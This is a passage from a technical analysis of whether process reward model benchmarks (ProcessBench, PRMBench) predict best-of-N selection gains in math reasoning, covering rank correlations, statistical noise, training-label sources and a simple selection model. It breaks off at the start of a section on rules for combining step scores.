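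| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Rank | Best-of-8 accuracy | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 1 | 69.3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 2 | 67.6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 3 | 64.9 | 3.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 4 | 64.8 | 5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 5 | 64.2 | 8 |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 31.5 | 6 | 64.2 | 8 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 7 | 62.0 | 10 |
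| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 31.2 | 8 | 61.6 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 9 | 64.3 | 6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 10 | 64.2 | 8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 11 | 64.9 | 3.5 |

Spearman's correlation uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each PRM. For *n* PRMs without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 101.5. With *n* = 11, the formula gives 0.54, and correcting for ties lowers this to 0.53.

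Zhang and colleagues introduced the two top-ranked PRMs. Each has the same rank on both measures, so removing them leaves the sum of squared rank differences at 101.5. But the denominator shrinks from 1,320 to 720, and the correlation falls to 0.14 after the correction for ties. Among the other nine PRMs, which are older or simpler, the ProcessBench score barely predicts the order in best-of-8. These nine are also the only ones that fail to beat majority voting.

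RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, by contrast, lowers the correlation substantially. It is last on ProcessBench but tied for third in selection, and it contributes 56.25 of the 101.5 total in squared rank differences. The same table gives a correlation of 0.53 with all eleven PRMs, 0.77 without this one, and 0.14 when two PRMs are left out as described above.

There is no good reason to discard the two strong PRMs, since a developer would want to know about exactly such models. Their results show that a large lead on ProcessBench can accompany a real gain in selection, but not that better detection of wrong steps caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues chose their training method after comparing variants on both tests, so they were looking for PRMs that do well on both. They also trained the PRMs on solutions by Qwen's mathematical models, the same family as the policy model. The best PRM is also by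 far the largest, with 72 billion parameters, which would help with almost any judging task.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ranked fourth of seven in the comparison by Song and colleagues, where QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the solutions, so its lead does not fully carry over to another policy model. Across the seven PRMs with both an accuracy in that paper's appendix and a ProcessBench score in the table above, the correlation between the two measures is 0.54, again calculated from the published averages.

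### The same PRMs measured again

Ding and colleagues reran many of the same PRMs with the same policy model and number of solutions, which provides a useful check. For the eleven of their PRMs that have a ProcessBench score, the correlation calculated from the two sets of averages is 0.83. It is still 0.74 without the two that score highest on ProcessBench, UniversalPRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

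Most of the difference from the Qwen comparison remains when only the eight PRMs common to both are included, so the choice of PRMs is not the main cause. For those eight, the correlation with ProcessBench is 0.77 using the accuracies from Ding and colleagues and 0.38 using those from Zhang and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the test sets, since Zhang and colleagues average over seven and Ding and colleagues over four. Restricting the Qwen averages to the four shared sets raises the correlation from 0.38 to 0.55. The rest of the gap must come from the newly sampled solutions and the aggregation rule. Ding and colleagues used the lowest step score, while Zhang and colleagues used the product of the step scores.

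Some PRMs' results differed considerably between the two runs. EurusPRM-Stage2 scored 4.2 points below majority voting in the Qwen comparison and 0.5 above it in the later one. On OlympiadBench alone, its accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.3% with the same policy model and *N*.

The two sets of best-of-8 accuracies have a rank correlation of only 0.71 across the eight PRMs they share. If two studies' rankings agree no better than this, a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 between benchmark scores and one study's accuracies is fairly good, and a much higher one would be partly due to luck.

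### How much could be chance

Two unrelated rankings can still correlate by chance, and with few PRMs that correlation can be large. The last column of the table gives the critical value. If the rankings were unrelated, Spearman's correlation would be at least this large, positive or negative, less than about 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Benchmark | PRMs | Spearman's correlation | Critical value |
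|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, two test sets | PRMBench | 7 | 0.00 | 0.786 |
| Song and colleagues, four test sets | PRMBench | 13 | 0.39 | 0.560 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ProcessBench | 11 | 0.53 | 0.618 |
| The same without the two new PRMs | ProcessBench | 9 | 0.14 | 0.700 |
| Ding and colleagues | ProcessBench | 11 | 0.83 | 0.618 |
| The same without the two highest scores | ProcessBench | 9 | 0.74 | 0.700 |

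Only the values from Ding and colleagues are statistically significant, but the others don't rule out a correlation. For the 0.53 from the Qwen comparison, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.86, which is consistent with either no correlation or a strong one.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the PRMs as independent. The eleven PRMs in the Qwen comparison come from five teams. Qwen made four of them, and Skywork, RLHFlow and the EurusPRM team made two each, usually with much the same training data or method. The two EurusPRMs rank nearly the same on both measures, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

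Each accuracy also has a sampling error, because the test sets are finite. For an accuracy *a* on *n* problems, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Three of the seven test sets in the Qwen comparison are small:

| Test set | Problems | Typical accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 272 | 38% | 2.9 points |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 385 | 71% | 2.3 points |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 43% | 1.9 points |
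| The other four | 1,319 to 5,000 | 48% to 97% | 0.5 to 0.9 points |

The average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, mostly from the small test sets, because all seven count equally. The standard error of the difference between two PRMs is smaller because both choose from the same solutions. It is about 0.4 points if one PRM succeeds and the other fails on a tenth of the problems, which is a plausible guess.

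Seven of the eleven PRMs have accuracies between 64.2% and 64.9%. No two of these seven differ by as much as two standard errors, and their spread is about what chance would produce if all seven were equally good. Their order is therefore almost uninformative, yet it makes up most of the ranking used to compute the correlation. The comparison separates only three groups: the two EurusPRMs at about 62%, these seven, and the two new Qwen PRMs.

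The middle group's ProcessBench scores run from 26.6 to 56.5, so a difference of 30 points in F1 came with no detectable difference in best-of-8 selection, while the increase from 56.5 to 73.5 came with a 2.7-point gain. A PRM may have to be quite good at finding wrong steps before this helps best-of-8, though two PRMs from one team are weak evidence for such a threshold.

Training adds another source of chance. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares four ways of training PRMs for problems with images, using three random seeds for each. Best-of-16 accuracy on a single test set varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.5 points, while the averages of the four methods span 1.5 points. A published PRM usually comes from one training run, and another run of the same recipe might have ranked several places higher or lower.

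### Which mistakes matter for selection

More PRMs and larger test sets would reduce the noise, but the correlation would probably still fall short of 1, because best-of-N does not reward the same things as the benchmarks. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) contains a formula that makes part of this precise. Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and the system returns an accepted one at random, or any solution if the verifier rejects them all. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. The chance that it accepts a random solution is then *q* = (1 − *p*)α + *p*(1 − β), and the accuracy of best-of-N is

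[1 − (1 − *q*)^N] × *p*(1 − β)/*q* + (1 − *q*)^N × *p*β/[(1 − *p*)(1 − α) + *p*β]

The left-hand term covers the case where the verifier accepts at least one solution, and the right-hand term the case where it accepts none.

Take two verifiers that have the same harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong and on correct solutions, 78.8, which is how ProcessBench would combine the two rates. The lenient one catches 70% of the wrong solutions and accepts 90% of the correct ones. The strict one catches 90% and accepts 70%. With eight solutions per problem, the formula gives:

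| Share of correct solutions | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 24.3% | 33.8% |

Verifiers with equal benchmark scores can differ by nine points in best-of-N selection. The strict verifier does better because rejecting a correct solution does little harm when other correct ones remain, whereas accepting a wrong one can make it the final answer.

Real PRMs do not follow the formula closely. EurusPRM-Stage2 locates more errors than RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B on all four parts of ProcessBench and accepts far fewer correct solutions, so it looks like the stricter of the two. Yet it was 2.9 points worse in the Qwen comparison and only 0.2 points better in Ding and colleagues' comparison. The formula assumes yes-or-no verdicts and the same *p* for every problem, whereas PRMs give graded scores, and their best-of-8 accuracy depends on whether the highest-scoring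 solution is correct.

A verifier can also select well without finding the wrong steps. Zhang and colleagues tested an outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, and had it score each solution step by step for ProcessBench. Its F1 was 38.9, lower than Skywork-PRM-7B's, but in best-of-8 it reached 68.9%, higher than every PRM except the largest. Best-of-N counts only final answers, so a model that has learned to recognize wrong answers doesn't need to locate the faulty step.

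Some PRMs seem to work in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that the two EurusPRMs, Math-Shepherd's PRM and Skywork-PRM-7B each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the two new Qwen PRMs. A PRM that gives a low score only at the end of a solution is penalized on ProcessBench, which tests whether it can find the first wrong step, but in best-of-8 a late low score works as well as an early one.

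### Larger and later comparisons

In a much larger study, Malik and colleagues tested 113 general-purpose reward models in best-of-N selection on seven test sets, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average best-of-N accuracy and their scores on RewardBench 2. With so many models, the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.82 to 0.91. The models' benchmark scores also varied widely, which makes their order easier to establish.

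RewardBench 2's 0.87 is a Pearson correlation, so it is not comparable with the Spearman values above. Pearson correlation uses the scores instead of their ranks and gives extreme values more weight, so a few models far above the rest can make it high by themselves. For the eleven PRMs in the Qwen comparison, it is 0.84 with the two new PRMs and 0.33 without them. This distortion is much less likely with 113 models than with eleven. RewardBench 2 also tests how well a reward model compares whole responses, which is close to what best-of-N requires, so its result provides little evidence about benchmarks for single steps.

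Small samples also occur outside mathematics. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with best-of-N results, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2, and presents this as evidence that the specialized benchmark predicts better. The p-values, 0.036 and 0.067 respectively, are consistent with a comparison of nine reward models. With nine models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes the correlation by 0.067, the full difference between the two benchmarks, if those models are four places apart in the other ranking.

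Since 2025, researchers have extended the question to other kinds of reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers language models that use tools such as web search. Models that judged whole runs more accurately also tended to judge single steps more accurately, although some with similar results on whole runs differed markedly on steps. This correlation is between two kinds of judging accuracy, so it doesn't measure gains in reasoning. In a separate best-of-8 experiment on GAIA, a question set for tool-using models, the best method filtered runs by outcome and then used step scores to choose among the rest. Every method stayed well below the pass@8 ceiling of 77.4%.

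*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests language models as judges of research agents, first with one good and one flawed run, then with a larger set that contains one good run. The judges were less accurate with the larger set, and the drop was greatest when they had to assess the whole process instead of the final result. Step-error benchmarks present one solution at a time, so they do not measure this difficulty, which can arise when a verifier is used to choose among many solutions.

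Most newer PRM studies in mathematics test selection more broadly than the 2025 comparisons did, but with few PRMs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, compare six PRMs' scores on the MATH part of ProcessBench with their results when used with Mistral and Qwen policy models. They conclude that accuracy in judging may not match performance in use, and recommend testing reward models in the setting they are meant for. With six PRMs, the critical value for the rank correlation is 0.886, so only almost perfect agreement would be statistically significant.

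Jia and colleagues also tested six PRMs on ProcessBench and in best-of-N selection, with three policy models and 500 problems from MATH. Following the original papers, they combined step scores by taking the product for three PRMs and the minimum for the other three. This is fair to each PRM, but a difference between two PRMs may come from the rules used to combine their scores. On 500 problems, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

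*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* averages results over six policy models and five values of *N* from 8 to 128, which removes much of the noise in any single combination. Its own PRM averaged 74.4%, slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels. Similar averages for twenty or more PRMs with known benchmark scores would be much better evidence of how well those scores predict best-of-N gains than any of the published tables.

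## What happens when only the training labels change

The PRMs in the published comparisons differ in base model, size, training problems and labels, so a weak correlation between benchmark score and gain could have many causes. Some teams have run a cleaner test by training several PRMs from one base model and changing mainly the labels. Changing the labels often moves ProcessBench or PRMBench scores by ten points or more but best-of-8 accuracy by only a few points, and the two measures do not always move in the same direction.

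### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained four PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and had each choose among eight solutions by that same model.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
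| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

The model trained on human labels scores highest on ProcessBench, followed by the models trained on judge labels and on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels. In best-of-8, the order of these three is reversed, so the rank correlation between the two measures is −1. Adding the model trained on Math-Shepherd data raises the correlation to 0.20, because that model does worst on both.

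The reversal depends on a small difference in best-of-8 scores. The PRM trained on human labels beat the one trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels by 16.4 points on ProcessBench but trailed it by only 1.0 on best-of-8, and most of that 1.0 comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven test sets. On Minerva Math, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels reached 41.9% and the one with human labels 37.1%, a difference of 13 problems out of 272. Without Minerva Math, the averages are 70.0% for Monte Carlo labels, 69.7% for judge labels and 69.6% for human labels. Across all seven test sets, all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which averaged 66.2%.

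In an earlier trial, Zhang and colleagues built a larger Monte Carlo set from about 500,000 problems, with six to eight solutions to each, and trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, but best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels. This gap is as large as the one between human and Monte Carlo labels, so a difference of about one point can easily arise even when benchmark scores are the same.

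The human-labelled set also differs from Qwen's own set in more than its labels. It is less than a third of the size, its problems all come from MATH, and another model wrote its solutions. Qwen's judge labels and Monte Carlo labels allow a much cleaner comparison, because they cover the same 860,000 solutions. Compared with Monte Carlo labels, judge labels gave a ProcessBench score 6.4 points higher and a best-of-8 accuracy 0.6 points lower. The ProcessBench difference is probably real, but the best-of-8 difference could easily be noise.

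### Correct steps and promising steps

Human labels record whether a step is correct, and Monte Carlo labels how promising it is. The two can disagree in either direction.

In the pencil problem, the step 120 − 45 = 85 is wrong, but a strong model might correct the error while finishing the solution and still arrive at 15. One such success would give the wrong step a hard label of 1. On an olympiad problem, all eight completions might fail after a correct first step, which would then get a label of 0.

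Ding and colleagues computed Monte Carlo labels for the ProcessBench solutions and compared them with the human labels. The two sets of labels disagreed about the first error in 56.2% of cases when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the completions, and in 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct did. Monte Carlo labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. With the Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved.

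The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels had the highest F1 of the three main label sources, with 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. On OlympiadBench it had the lowest, with 19.4 against 50.7 for human labels and 39.4 for judge labels. It accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct OlympiadBench solutions, whereas the PRM trained on judge labels accepted 97.1%. If the Monte Carlo PRM had learned to estimate the chance of success, it would tend to give low scores even to correct steps in hard problems.

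A stricter rule for Monte Carlo labels doesn't solve the problem. As Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct, the PRMs got worse on both ProcessBench and best-of-8. A higher threshold catches more of the wrong steps that a strong model can repair, but it also marks more correct steps as wrong.

### Right answers from flawed steps

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed order to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. A PRM that detects the flaw may rank such a solution below one with a wrong answer, whereas a PRM that estimates the chance of a right answer is less likely to give it a low score.

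There is good evidence that solutions with right answers often contain flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and checked the ones with right answers by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. According to the ProcessBench labels, 3.5% of solutions with right answers have a flawed step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

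PRMs also differ greatly in how many of these flaws they find. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The table shows the share of these in which each of three PRMs with the same base model located the first error. The rates pool all 521 cases because a plain average over the four subsets would give too much weight to GSM8K, which has only seven of them.

| PRM | Labels | Errors located |
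|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 55.7% |

The other teams' PRMs in the same comparison located 10% to 22%. They include the four that often give their lowest score to the final step.

Whether detecting these flaws lowers accuracy is less clear. If the human-labelled PRM lost accuracy by rejecting right answers with flawed reasoning, it should lose most on test sets where such solutions are common. But on OlympiadBench it reached 44.0%, slightly more than the PRMs with judge labels (43.7%) and Monte Carlo labels (43.6%). It lost most on Minerva Math and on the science questions of MMLU STEM, which are unlike the MATH problems its annotators had labelled. A narrow training set explains those losses at least as well as strictness about flawed steps.

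Zhang and colleagues also conclude that tolerance of flawed reasoning leads to "inflated" best-of-N scores. Whether that word is fair depends on the system's purpose. If a developer only wants right answers, a right answer reached through a flawed step still counts, and the score is not inflated. If the reasoning must also be sound, for example because students will read the solutions, best-of-N accuracy overstates how often the system meets its users' needs.

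### Labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo and judge labels put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The PRM trained on this set did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels alone, and about as well as the one trained on judge labels. All three PRMs scored nearly the same in best-of-8.

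The team used the same filter on a larger scale for its released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, keeping 1.5 million of 3 million samples. This model has the same base model as the PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd and PRM800K data, so the three can be compared in several settings. The Chinese results are averages over three test sets.

| Test | Math-Shepherd labels (F1 28.9) | PRM800K labels (F1 56.5) | Filtered labels (F1 73.5) | Majority vote |
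|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B policy model, best-of-8 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| 7B policy model, best-of-64 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| 72B policy model, best-of-8 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| 7B policy model, Chinese, best-of-8 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| 72B policy model, Chinese, best-of-8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 84.4 | 83.2 |

The PRM with filtered labels comes first every time, though its lead shrinks to 0.4 points with the 72B policy model on the English test sets. The other two are never more than 0.6 points apart, and their order varies from row to row, even though their ProcessBench scores differ by 27.6 points. The PRM with filtered labels may lead partly because it was trained on more than five times as many samples as the one trained on PRM800K.

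### Cleaner Monte Carlo labels

Ding and colleagues tried to remove the errors from Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge. They first estimated how often the labelling model solves each problem, which they call its self-confidence, and then used only problems on which this rate was high. For those problems they made three changes:

- They computed step labels only for solutions with a wrong final answer, and treated solutions with a right answer as correct throughout.
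- For the two steps before the apparent first error, they used soft labels, because Monte Carlo labels often place the error slightly too late.
- They divided the soft labels by the model's self-confidence, so that labels from weak and strong models would be comparable.

On ProcessBench, this procedure reduced the share of faulty labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. But, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot teach a PRM to detect flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because it labels every step in those solutions correct.

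The two measures also diverge for their better PRM, SCAN-Pro. It scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, 14.4 points below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, yet both reached 70.1% in best-of-8 with solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the kind of supervision. Monte Carlo labels derive from final answers, so they carry a strong signal about the whole solution, while a capable judge can identify the exact step that went wrong.

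A small analysis of 60 errors from ProcessBench is consistent with that account. The PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. A calculation error usually changes the final answer, whereas a gap in the logic often doesn't, so these strengths probably help more in best-of-N than on ProcessBench.

Filtering the training labels with a judge model improved both measures. Ding and colleagues started with their smaller PRM, SCAN-Base, which had scored 69.1% in best-of-8 and 56.8 on ProcessBench. They filtered its labels with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and the new PRM scored 70.3% and 60.8, closing about a quarter of SCAN-Base's gap to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench. With the same filter, ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave only 69.0% and 52.5, so more accurate Monte Carlo labels also improved both results. Neither comparison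 suggests that improving one measure requires sacrificing the other.

The results were quite different when another policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 55.4%, behind SCAN-Pro (57.2%), SCAN-Base (56.6%) and the PRM trained on PRM800K (56.3%), all of which have lower ProcessBench scores. SCAN-Pro's training data included solutions by a smaller Llama model, which may have helped it, but SCAN-Base was trained only on Qwen solutions.

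Ding and colleagues' two tests share ten PRMs that have a ProcessBench score. The rank correlation between that score and best-of-8 accuracy is 0.84 with Qwen's solutions and 0.20 with Llama's. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Llama test separates the PRMs better, with accuracies spanning 4.3 points compared with 1.8 in the Qwen test. The high correlation for one policy model is therefore weak evidence of how well the score predicts accuracy for another.

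### Comparisons from 2026

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, label steps without Monte Carlo completions. They measure how much a step raises a language model's log-probability of the right answer, then subtract the average rise for several plausible wrong answers, because a good step should make the right answer more likely and wrong answers less likely. Computing these labels took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling.

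Lee and colleagues trained PRMs from Qwen3-4B-Base on 80,000 solutions with four kinds of label. The "progress" labels add a second model's change in success rate to the Monte Carlo estimate. The "merged" labels use Monte Carlo for the first step and the new method for the rest.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMScore | Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
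| Progress | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Contrastive | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Merged | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

PRMBench scores rank the four methods in the same order as best-of-8 accuracy, and ProcessBench scores swap only one pair. But the best-of-8 accuracies span only 4.0 points on 500 problems, and each has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In another experiment, the paper reports 50.4% for what appears to be the same contrastive method, 2.2 points above the figure in the table.

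Benchmark scores and accuracy agree less well in other results from the same paper. Lee and colleagues tried using Monte Carlo labels for the first two or three steps before switching methods. With three such steps, accuracy rose to 56.6% although the PRMScore dropped to 56.7. Adding both variants to the four PRMs lowers the correlation between accuracy and PRMBench scores from 1 to 0.43. When Llama-3.2-1B produced the labels, the contrastive labels gave a PRMScore about 40 points higher than Monte Carlo labels did (59.1 against 18.6), but best-of-8 accuracy was slightly lower (47.6% against 48.0%).

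Lee and colleagues also varied the training objective. The PRM with the highest ProcessBench score, 37.9, was trained on Monte Carlo labels with a loss that ranks steps against each other. It had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy of the six PRMs in that experiment, 44.0%.

Jia and colleagues compared six training methods on the Math-Shepherd solutions, again starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Their own method, LCA, uses no step labels. The PRM estimates an error probability for each step, and a weighted average combines these into one error probability for the solution. Training compares that probability with whether the final answer was right. The weights favour the steps with the highest error probability, since one bad step is enough to spoil a solution.

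| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Average best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

LCA leads on both ProcessBench and selection, but the correlation between the two measures is only 0.14 across all six methods and −0.5 among the other five. Math-Shepherd and SCAN, which both use Monte Carlo labels, have the lowest ProcessBench scores but rank just behind LCA in selection. This resembles the reversal in the Qwen data, but it doesn't hold for all such labels, because OmegaPRM also uses Monte Carlo completions and is the worst at selection. The methods differ in their training objective as well as their labels, and Jia and colleagues tuned an LCA setting on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

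In *SPRM*, Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) also start from final answers alone. They train a model to predict from all the steps whether a solution succeeds, then divide the prediction among the steps with a method based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The one comparable PRM, also based on Qwen3-4B, copies the final result to every step. SPRM beats it by 60.0 to 35.5 on ProcessBench and by 62.4 to 47.2 on PRMBench.

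Bao and colleagues report that SPRM selects answers better in mathematics too. For programming, they trained new versions of both PRMs on code and tested them on 134 problems. SPRM led by 46.2% to 44.0% in best-of-8 and by 52.1% to 48.6% in best-of-32, where the gap amounts to about five problems.

The next table gives the rank correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N accuracy for PRMs that share a base model. The correlations are calculated from the published averages.

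| Comparison | PRMs | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 0.20 | – |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen solutions | 5 | 0.87 | – |
| Ding and colleagues, Llama solutions | 4 | −0.20 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, four kinds of label | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lee and colleagues, two kinds of label, three objectives | 6 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| Jia and colleagues | 6 | 0.14 | – |
| Bao and colleagues | 2 | Same order | Same order |

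None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, and with only four PRMs, even a perfect match would not be. Publication bias may also raise them. Lee, Jia and Bao each introduce a method that comes first or nearly first on both kinds of test, and a method that did well on one and badly on the other would be harder to publish. PRMBench looks better than ProcessBench here, but the evidence comes from one paper and one set of 500 problems.

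In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) went furthest by removing the human labels altogether. They trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the PRM800K solutions, one of them with the human labels. For the other, they used the probabilities that the base model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers after each step when it judged many solutions together. Best-of-8 accuracy over three test sets was 60.0% with human labels and 60.1% without them.

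Gadetsky and colleagues take such results as evidence that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. That may be true, but this test could hardly have shown otherwise. All ten PRMs, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and much weaker error detectors, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while accuracy on a single test set varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points.

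### A simple model of selection

A little statistics helps to explain why large differences in benchmark score can produce small or even reversed differences in best-of-N. Consider many solutions to one problem, and suppose that their quality and their verifier scores both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of ρ between the two. A solution that scores *s* standard deviations above the mean will then be, on average, ρ*s* standard deviations above the mean in quality. Best-of-N takes the highest of N scores, so

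expected gain = ρ × *m*(N) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and *m*(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.42 for N = 8, 2.07 for N = 32 and 2.34 for N = 64.

The correlation has to hold among solutions to the same problem. A PRM that gives high scores to every solution to an easy problem and low scores to every solution to a hard one could show a strong correlation across a mix of problems, yet be useless for choosing among eight attempts at one problem. Conversely, lowering every score for a problem by the same amount can reduce a PRM's F1 but doesn't change how it ranks the solutions.

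"Quality" can also mean either a right answer or sound reasoning. Suppose 50% of the solutions to a problem have the right answer and 30% are sound throughout. Verifier A's scores depend only on soundness and have a correlation of 0.50 with it. Verifier B's scores depend only on whether the answer is right, with a correlation of 0.40. For right or wrong answers, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so verifier B's gain with eight solutions is 0.40 × 1.42 × 0.5, or 28 percentage points.

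| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with soundness | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with a right answer | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Chosen solution is sound | 63% | 47% |
| Chosen solution has the right answer | 73% | 78% |

Verifier A is much better at judging reasoning, but it scores five points lower in best-of-8. This reversal comes from the 20% of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and it would occur even without measurement error.

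Differences between PRMs shrink in published averages because the choice of verifier has no effect on problems where all eight solutions are right or all are wrong. If a fifth of the problems have both right and wrong solutions, with an average σ of 0.4, then by the same formula, raising ρ by 0.1 would improve overall accuracy by only 0.2 × 0.1 × 1.42 × 0.4, or about 1.1 points. This is roughly the gap between human and Monte Carlo labels in the Qwen comparison.

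The model is only a rough guide, because an answer is either right or wrong and cannot follow a normal distribution. With half the solutions right and ρ = 0.8, the formula predicts an accuracy of 107%. It can also fail at realistic correlations as N grows. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, LCA and ImplicitPRM both raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 44.6% to 59.4% with eight solutions, so the formula predicts the same accuracy for both methods at every larger N.

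| N | Predicted for both | LCA | ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| 64 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 62.8 |

The prediction is good for LCA and about six points too high for ImplicitPRM. With solutions by Mistral-7B, ImplicitPRM's accuracy fell from 19.0% to 17.6% as N grew. Under the model, accuracy cannot fall this way for any verifier with a positive correlation. Bao and colleagues saw a similar decline on two test sets for the PRM trained on labels that copy the final result to every step. The likely cause is that a larger sample contains more wrong solutions that the verifier badly overrates, and a single correlation across all scores cannot describe how a verifier behaves at the highest scores.

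Prompted judges also depart from the model because their scores can be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview judge every step as correct or incorrect and chose the solution with the largest share of correct steps. QwQ scores 71.5 on ProcessBench but reached only 65.3% in best-of-8, less than majority voting. Several of the eight solutions probably had no flagged steps and tied for first place. When QwQ instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 67.6%, the same as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The tournament did not help every judge. With solutions by the 72B policy model, it raised QwQ's accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% but lowered that of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 69.0% to 67.7%.

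## How the rule for combining step scores changes the result

ProcessBench and PRMBench test a PRM's scoring of single steps, but best-of-N requires one score for each solution. Neither benchmark tests the rule that combines the step scores into that one score. A PRM can therefore move up or down several places in a best-of-N ranking when the rule changes, while its benchmark score stays the same. Researchers have no standard rule. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, Ding and colleagues took the lowest, and Gadetsky and colleagues took the last.

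### Five rules

| Rule | Score of a solution with *T* steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
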